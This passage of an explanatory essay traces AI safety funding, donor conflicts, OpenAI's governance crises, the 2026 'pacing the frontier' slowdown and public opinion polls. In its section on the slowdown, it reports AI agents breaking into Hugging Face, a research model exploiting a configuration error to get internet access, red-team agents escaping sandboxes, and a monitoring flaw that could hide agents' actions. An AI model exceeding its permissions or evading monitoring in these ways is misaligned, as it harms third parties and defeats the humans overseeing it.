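Open Philanthropy was much more cautious with MIRI. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support* (2017) reports that it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the research, whose technical quality it found hard to judge. The next year it added $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what it gave OpenAI. In 2021, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley received a five-year grant of about $11 million. The multi-year grants come to $10 million a year for OpenAI, about $2.2 million for Berkeley and $1.25 million for MIRI. One year of OpenAI's grant exceeded the $9 million that everyone supposedly spent on AI safety in 2017, so that estimate must have left it out.

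Open Philanthropy's grant was 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but the backers paid only a fraction of that. Tax filings show that the non-profit received $133.2 million in donations from its founding through 2021, according to TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI funding controversy*. If Open Philanthropy paid in full, it supplied about 23 per cent of those donations. OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, which is roughly the same total. By those figures, Open Philanthropy gave about a third of the money that did not come from Musk.

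Some people in the community think the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so brought dangerous AI closer. Moskovitz and other defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised money slightly earlier or from someone else. A participant in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* remembers Altman treating the grant as a friendly invitation that Open Philanthropy was free to decline.

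Altman's testimony in the 2026 trial complicates that defence. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026) reports him saying that the suspension left OpenAI running "on a shoestring". OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and raised just under $50 million. If Open Philanthropy paid its grant in equal instalments, it gave $10 million that year, about a fifth of the total. Altman may not have needed the money when he accepted it, but he seems to have needed it a year later. The grant helped OpenAI through a bad year, though it cannot have created the laboratory, which was already more than a year old.

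Hoffman (2017) noted in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI was instead getting the endorsement of the leading funder of AI safety. Another donor could have replaced the money, but hardly anyone else could have offered that endorsement.

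### How a few funders shaped the research

Campos and Schiff explain why a funder's opinions matter so much in this field. A donor to an environmental group can measure water quality or carbon dioxide, but nobody can measure whether a grant made extinction less likely. Funders therefore rely on indirect signs of progress, which they choose according to what they already believe about AI. A researcher who thinks the funder is mistaken has few results to cite as evidence.

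Karnofsky, Christiano and Amodei, unlike MIRI's researchers, expected AI to progress gradually, giving researchers time to learn from existing systems, and the best of these belonged to companies. According to Campos and Schiff, Open Philanthropy's money spread this view and tied the community more closely to the industry. Critics have called the field a "near-monoculture", though Campos and Schiff attribute this partly to the rationalists' habits of thought.

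MIRI depended less on Open Philanthropy than most groups did, because cryptocurrency owners liked it. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave it $15.6 million and Buterin gave it $4 million, together about five times what Open Philanthropy had promised it over three years.

Open Philanthropy knew dependence was a danger. It wrote in 2017 that it often hesitated to supply too large a share of any organisation's budget. It was comfortable with its share at OpenAI, which had other donors, but less so with its shares at other groups in the field. Its funding therefore gave it more power over small non-profits than over OpenAI, the organisation it most wanted to influence.

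Since then Coefficient Giving has sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator who proposes it. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving, who had helped bring language models to DeepMind. Speed makes sense to people who think powerful AI may be a few years away, but it leaves much to the judgement of a few grantmakers.

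Personal ties made that judgement harder for outsiders to trust. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Such ties were hard to avoid when so few people understood both machine learning and the argument about its dangers, and Open Philanthropy did at least disclose them.

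The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes a newer case. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021 and attends its board as an observer. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, a non-profit founded by Campos, which rates how AI companies manage risk. SaferAI's advisory board includes an Anthropic researcher. The article accepts that SaferAI's downgrades suggest its ratings are not simply friendly, but objects that SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest and that no regulator requires one.

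### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. By August it had granted about $32 million for AI safety. It gave $5 million to the research group Ought, $1.5 million to Lionel Levine of Cornell University for alignment theory, and $250,000 to AI Impacts for its survey of machine learning researchers.

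FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed. Many recipients had to return money they had received since 11 August. A group could therefore lose a grant it had already budgeted for and any renewal it expected. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

Several new funders appeared in 2023, but they were small. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reports that four of them together committed between $8.5 million and $9.7 million that year, some of it for causes other than AI safety. That was less than a third of what FTX's fund had granted for AI safety in about six months.

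Effective altruists say they learned not to rely too heavily on one donor. That was hard to do in AI safety, because Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was by far the largest donor left after Bankman-Fried was gone. It has been trying to recruit others. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), in 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

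### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Much of the next money will come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. When the company listed on the stock market in late 2026, at a value of $1.5 trillion, that pledge was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) reports that the fund will not pay for lobbying or political donations. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, since the donors may prefer global health or animal welfare.

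In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their share prices. She starts with Redwood Research, a safety non-profit that OpenAI brought in after a group of its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years and expects the next wave of donations to come from people who own AI stock.

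Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake to an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but charitable money that comes from AI shares still rises and falls with the share price. If a safety group's findings led to a law that halved Anthropic's share price, the founders' pledge would fall to $56 billion, shrinking a fund the group hoped to draw on. This gives the group a reason to keep quiet even if nobody tells it to. The effect also reaches charities unrelated to AI, as Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) illustrates.

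The problem is more direct with the OpenAI Foundation, whose $130 billion is mostly a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI. It would be odd for the foundation to sell shares to pay for criticism of the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* reports that non-profit critics received subpoenas in litigation over OpenAI's restructuring. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition that watches the company, asked whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

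### The funding as a political charge

Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI policy fellows in Washington. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies automated systems, later used this reporting against the donors. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) points out that Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich then became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The example shows that donors could buy access, but it doesn't show what Katz advised or whether Heinrich would have acted differently without him.

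AlgorithmWatch wants stricter control of the AI systems that people already use, but in 2025 opponents of regulation took up the same charge. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and argued that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reports that he relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion to a small group that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. That total is plausible, since Open Philanthropy's share alone came to about $850 million by the end of 2025, adding its later totals to Campos and Schiff's figure. But the total does not show that the money caused the distrust, since people can worry about losing their jobs without having heard of existential risk.

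Later figures are harder to believe. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, from Pixel Envy, quotes a report by the Bull Moose Project claiming that a network around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. Coefficient's own totals for AI safety reach only about $2 billion, even including all of 2026, so the report's figures must include other donors or other causes, such as malaria nets.

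By September 2026 some critics were describing the donors as a front for Anthropic, as Crozier (2026) did in the *Washington Examiner* article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* attacked Tarbell, a programme that pays the salaries of reporters who cover AI at newsrooms including Bloomberg and *The Guardian*. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration has also attacked effective altruism for promoting "doom", which the movement's critics consider a distraction from the public's own worries.

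Many of the attackers have rich backers too. The *New York Post* article that publicised the $5.9 billion figure quotes Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. The group has ties to Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Nine years earlier, OpenAI had taken Open Philanthropy's $30 million. *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, links the same network to anonymous accounts that mock people who fear AI.

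AI companies also fund opposing sides in the same elections. The writer Molly White found that in one New York congressional primary, a committee with money from OpenAI and Andreessen's firm spent $6.3 million against Alex Bores, a candidate who favours regulation. A committee that Anthropic backs spent about $3.5 million for him. In the 2026 midterm campaign, AI companies, their executives and their investors have given more than $180 million to political groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The safety donors are therefore not unusual in using private wealth to influence AI policy, but that is no reason to trust them more.

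### Who else would have paid

The donors' best defence is that for years almost nobody else was willing to fund the work, so researchers who didn't want to depend on a billionaire would mostly have had to work on something else. Academic funding from outside effective altruism came to perhaps $1 million in an ordinary year. When the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on AI safety for 2023 and 2024, Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of the money.

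This defence is weaker for the years after ChatGPT's release. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the newest AI models, more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year. Governments could pay once they cared, so the donors' near-monopoly in later years was partly due to how quickly their own giving grew.

The donors have also paid people who make trouble for AI companies. Redwood helped investigate OpenAI, and Coefficient Giving is renewing its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years. Epoch publishes data on how fast AI is advancing. Tallinn's stated priorities include certifying data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Several of these could cost Anthropic money, so he is unlikely to have chosen them only to protect his stake in the company.

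Criticism of the funders' own strategy has received less funding. A researcher who thought the OpenAI grant was a serious mistake had few funders to apply to, and the largest was the organisation that had made the grant.

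## What influence over company leaders achieved

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of its OpenAI grant to come from influence. The people who had befriended Hassabis, Musk and Altman were in effect making a similar bet, that a leader who thought AI could kill everyone would still act on that belief when it became expensive. Leaders have repeatedly had to choose whether to do so since Google bought DeepMind.

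### DeepMind's safeguards

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms reportedly included an ethics board to oversee DeepMind's technology and a ban on its military use. Google never published the board's membership, and the only meeting on record is one that Musk dismissed as a sham. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would give independent overseers a say over AGI. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks.

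Two years later, under pressure from ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both. In February 2025 Google removed from its published principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the accompanying blog post, which argued that democracies should lead in AI.

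Hassabis had the most bargaining power just before he sold DeepMind. Afterwards it needed Google's money and computers, and he could not easily threaten to take away a laboratory he no longer owned. He did gain influence over all of Google's AI research, which he may have valued more than a board, but no outsider could hold Google to its original promises.

### OpenAI's charter and the dismissal of Altman

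OpenAI's founders instead built their safeguard into its ownership, with a non-profit board that would control the laboratory and answer to its mission. In a charter published in April 2018, OpenAI said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. This would typically apply if the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

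OpenAI pledged to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to assist it instead. Bostrom's model of racing teams implied this remedy, because a leader has no reason to hurry to beat a rival that has joined it. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which rivals were safety-conscious and how close they were to building AGI.

Money strained the arrangement within a year. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, with any further returns going to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and far more later. OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025, although the non-profit kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

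The board used its power once, on 17 November 2023, when four of its six members dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo of the website Quora, Tasha McCauley, who had ties to effective altruism, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. Microsoft offered to hire everyone at OpenAI, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept. Altman returned within five days, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost their seats.

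Many commentators saw Altman's dismissal as a revolt by people afraid of AI, but a law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that its members had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The two accounts are compatible, because directors cannot judge whether a chief executive is being careful if they cannot rely on what he tells them.

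According to Hagey's book, Thiel warned Altman at a party days before the dismissal that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half of OpenAI's staff to believe in the danger. If Thiel was right, the belief had little effect on what they did, because more than nine in ten employees sided with Altman. Even employees who feared AGI had other reasons to side with him. The board had barely explained its decision, and the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run a laboratory without its staff or Microsoft's computers.

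### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to solve the alignment of superintelligence in four years. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date, which did not include any it acquired later. If OpenAI had 100 units at the time and doubled its supply every year, it would have 1,600 four years later, and the promised 20 units would be just over 1 per cent of them.

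*Fortune* reported that the team never got the promised computing power and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for much smaller amounts. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled for computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Employees who left also learned that they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman apologised and dropped the rule after the news site Vox exposed it.

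Google could overrule Hassabis, and OpenAI's employees could defy its directors, but Altman could give a research team its computing power without a regulator's permission or a rival's cooperation. Although he had publicly warned about superhuman machines, OpenAI still gave priority to its products.

### The slowdown of 2026

In July 2026, the same month a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and by September their chief executives were using the phrase.

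OpenAI acted first. Axios reported in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before it resumed training on 1 October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for public release that month, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

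OpenAI lost time and sales in a close race because of these decisions. But each followed a failure that would have alarmed any company, and a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

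In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed more than an emergency pause. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and a limit on the pace of development, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

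Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario [Amodei] that we need to pace the frontier," and supported giving independent evaluators access (Republic World, *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*). Musk also responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Karpf agrees that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but objects that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public. Albergotti (2026, *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*) suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest models might not be the best sales pitch anyway.

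A slowdown that binds every developer benefits the leader, because rivals can't catch up. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. The commercial benefit is a reason to suspect his proposal, but it also makes companies more likely to accept it.

Amodei also defended not having asked for a slowdown sooner. He argued that slowing down to study the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because they were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous models. His point about experiments is fair, but anyone who shared Legg's fear that making AI safe would take longer than building AGI still had reason to want the extra years.

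### What Anthropic asked lawmakers for

In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. States might lose the power to pass stronger laws. Anthropic had spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

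*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as on the defensive. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) recalled Anthropic's long-standing argument that a leading AI company gains a say in Washington and can press for adequate rules there. He judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and thought it would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than if no new law were passed.

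Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill turned the company's existing proposals into legislative text for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything it wanted. He wrote that the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language and that Anthropic would revise the section on state laws. The blogger thezvi reprints this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and answers that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for.

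Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy institute LawAI, was at first more forgiving. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a comment in which he gave Anthropic some credit for a "pretty reasonable" bill, which was more than its rivals had offered. He pointed out that someone who took safety seriously might still limit emergency shutdown powers, because a president who disliked a particular company could abuse them.

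On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for much stronger legislation than his lobbyists had drafted.

| | Draft bill, October | Amodei's proposals for law, November | Anthropic's own practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model helps to build the next | Omitted | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Imminent risk above the thresholds for damage or casualties | Unacceptable risk, at training, internal use or release | Company's own judgement |
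| Outside evaluators | Auditors on a continuing basis | Employee-like access at every leading company | Evaluators at work, with partial access |
| State laws | Federal law overrides some | States free to go further in most areas | – |

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, though smaller experiments would continue. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 people would follow. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, which makes it the best example in 2026 of a leader choosing caution before anything forced him to.

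It is unclear how much Amodei gave up. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Investors may have expected the company to lose little from the delay, or they may have liked the prospect of rules that would also bind its rivals. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei called the company's measures experiments, not permanent commitments. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that even the September promise has weakened, because companies that let evaluators in still want to protect their trade secrets and have not given them everything an employee can see.

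By then Bullock had lost patience. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him calling the essay very good but predicting that Anthropic would go on opposing strong safety laws. As a test, he proposed writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raised a more basic objection, that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval might only give companies official backing to carry on.

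OpenAI replied to Amodei within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and said developers could relax these limits as safety methods improve.

They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. More capable models usually have lower perplexity, but perplexity does not measure what a model will try to do. OpenAI also said that developers should keep competing while cooperating on standards, so that no one company dominates. In 2018, it had promised to stop competing if a careful rival pulled ahead.

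### The 2023 statement on extinction

Defenders of the strategy can concede most of the broken promises and still claim a large success. In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who headed the three companies at the front of the field, joined Hinton and Bengio in signing a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. A warning from the company heads was harder for politicians to dismiss than one from a worried blogger. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had met all three six days earlier, and in November he hosted an international summit on AI safety.

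Defenders argue that without those companies, the leaders of the field would have been people like Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, or Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has said he never once worried about the technology. Campaigners who want to stop AI would have lacked one of their favourite arguments, that even its makers admit the danger. Critics answer that the fairer comparison is with the same executives saying plainly what they feared and what should follow from it, instead of sending the mixed signals they did.

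The pattern also counts against the theory that companies invented the danger to advertise their products. The richest technology companies mostly played the danger down, which they would be unlikely to do if fear helped sales. Altman had written about it before OpenAI existed, and he became more cheerful as the company grew. Shortly before his dismissal in 2023, he said he did not think we would all go extinct. In a September 2024 essay on the future, the only drawback he specified was disruption to jobs. He may have changed his mind, or by then he may have been talking to investors and regulators.

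Ngo, in *What just happened?*, describes a drawback of access to such people. He thinks the community gave Altman, and to a lesser extent Amodei, the benefit of the doubt for years, because its members feared criticising powerful people in public and preferred to assume their mistakes were honest. If he is right, the community had the least influence over leaders when they broke their promises to it, because they could expect its members to stay polite.

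### Companies with unconvinced leaders

If belief in AI risk made leaders more careful, their companies should have behaved differently from Meta. The table roughly compares the companies by when each first published a framework for handling catastrophic risks and by its position on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against mass harm. The last column gives the Future of Life Institute's safety grades from July 2025.

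| Company | First framework | SB 1047 | Safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Qualified support after amendments | Signed | C+ |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Opposed | Signed | C |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Google opposed | Signed | C− |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Musk supported | Signed | D |
| Meta | February 2025 | Opposed | Refused | D |

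The three companies whose heads signed the 2023 statement published their safety frameworks nine to eighteen months before Meta did. Meta published its own after governments at a summit in Seoul had asked companies to do so, so modest official pressure produced much the same document. OpenAI and Google joined Meta in opposing the bill that would have bound them, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

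Musk's case suggests that a leader's belief in AI risk is not enough to make a company careful. He had warned about AI longer and more loudly than any other executive, and in March 2023, the year he founded xAI, he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In July 2025 xAI released a leading model without the safety report that its rivals normally publish, and its safety grade was no better than Meta's. The institute that awards the grades has firm views about what safety requires and may favour companies that share its vocabulary, but any such bias should have helped Musk, who was once its largest donor.

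Meta has also slowed down. Zuckerberg answered Amodei's September call by implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and the Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. The incidents alone would therefore probably have prompted some of the caution of 2026, even at companies whose leaders had never taken the argument about extinction seriously.

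## The public as a late audience

Voters can press governments to restrain AI companies whose leaders will not restrain themselves, but before 2023 the people worried about AI risk seldom addressed the public. Anyone could buy Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or a ticket to the Singularity Summit, but neither gave ordinary people much to do about the risk. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that, apart from doing research, MIRI had mostly tried to reach people who might do technical work on alignment themselves.

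### Why nobody was ready in 2023

In mid-2023 a LessWrong reader of at least ten years asked on the site why the community had been so unprepared for the sudden public interest in AI that followed ChatGPT. The reader thought the community could have spent the 2010s training spokespeople, hiring policy advocates and writing explanations for every level of education.

Several people replied that they had once expected a few gifted programmers, perhaps in a basement, to build an AGI that would then improve itself very quickly. In that case, campaigning for regulation made little sense, because legislators would not know whom to regulate or have time to respond. The Institute's small-team plan was based on a similar expectation. The reader accepted this but pointed out that large companies had been training impressive language models for two or three years before ChatGPT.

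A former staff member of Bostrom's institute blamed a shortage of people. Around 2019 the staff began designing a way to test public messages about existential risk, but the project made no progress. The institute had dozens of such projects, each big enough for a whole organisation, and could spare about a fifth of one junior person's time. Its senior people had other work, such as *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, which the former staff member believes influenced officials at the United Nations.

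Money was easier to find than people. Another reply suggested a large donor should have spent up to $1 million on five to ten accessible books about AI, engineered diseases and similar dangers. Open Philanthropy had promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

Some members also distrusted mass persuasion. According to one reply, people at MIRI, CFAR and LessWrong more or less actively resisted mass marketing, partly because they did not want a mass movement whose members could not argue in the forum's careful style. In 2022 a contest for one-line arguments about AI risk caused a row on LessWrong, where many readers found it too political. One organiser thought such norms were fair for a research forum but had discouraged the advocacy many members later wanted.

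Others denied that the community had failed, pointing to sympathetic articles in nearly every major Western newspaper and British government funding for safety research. A researcher linked to the Center for AI Safety saw the change coming at a rich person's party in 2022, before ChatGPT, when he noticed that well-connected guests were growing anxious about AI. He gave up much of his technical work to write for experts and the public. A researcher at an AI company had also expected the subject to become mainstream, but not so fast. He had assumed that the community could ask for more as it convinced more people, and wished it had kept some "huge asks" ready.

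### The *TIME* essay and MIRI's change of course

In March 2023, a week after the open letter asking for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky published an essay in *TIME* arguing that a pause was not enough. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and thought governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. He wrote that if somebody built an AI that was too powerful under present conditions, he expected everyone on Earth to die shortly afterwards.

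For a week the essay was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website, Bourgon reports. Visits show curiosity rather than agreement, but MIRI's staff were also surprised by how reasonably people without technical training responded. One convert was John Sherman, a television and video producer from Baltimore who knew nothing about AI when he came across the essay. He now runs a non-profit that explains the risk of extinction to ordinary people, according to Transformer's spring 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

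MIRI cut its public outreach in 2013 to concentrate on mathematics, but ten years later it made outreach its priority. Bourgon gives two reasons. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-4 and its predecessor were better than some of the staff had expected. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away. The public and politicians were also taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

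MIRI's main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Bourgon thought this was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than the other plans he knew of. MIRI called public communication and policy change its new top priority in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

One staff member dissented in a footnote to Bourgon's update. They thought MIRI was better at research than at campaigning, and that technical arguments to government scientists, regulators and company decision makers would achieve more than philosophical arguments to the public.

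MIRI's communications team set out its plan in May 2024. Advisers had told it to stay within the Overton window, the range of proposals that people can make without seeming extreme. "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it," the team answered. It argued that other groups were already making compromises, that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them, and that mild language would never produce drastic laws. The team mainly wanted to reach policymakers and their advisers, but also the voters whom elected politicians try to please. It hoped to find a main spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were limited.

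Yudkowsky nevertheless wrote the campaign's central work, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. It argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every person on Earth will die. The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* non-fiction list, and MIRI (2025) lists supporters including the economist Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Reviewers were sharply divided. The book cost more to write and promote than it earned, as MIRI had expected.

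MIRI says several members of Congress told it the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI was asking for donations at the time, so it had a reason to stress good news, though it also admitted it was too early to judge the book's effect.

### What the polls measure

Most Americans already agreed with much of this before the book appeared. In September 2023, the think tank AI Policy Institute commissioned a poll in which 63 per cent of voters wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. Three years later, other pollsters got similar answers to different questions. The table takes its polls and question wording from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

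| Poll | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Should regulation aim to actively prevent superintelligence? | 63% of voters said yes |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | What should happen to AI development? | Most favoured slowing it, not stopping it |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 US adults, online | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
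| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 US adults, online | Does safe development matter more than the US staying ahead? | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, at about the right speed or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

The 2023 poll suggests that MIRI never faced a hostile public, since most voters favoured preventing superintelligence before MIRI had a campaign to persuade them. Campaigners can take less credit for the 2026 answers, because by then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and the heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of respondents had followed the news about those calls.

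Many people also hold these opinions loosely. When Reuters/Ipsos asked about AI's effect on society, 39 per cent called it negative and 11 per cent positive, so half gave neither answer. People may also have other dangers in mind. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A Minnesota truck driver told an AP reporter that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, before mentioning *Terminator*. According to Transformer, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 Seismic poll.

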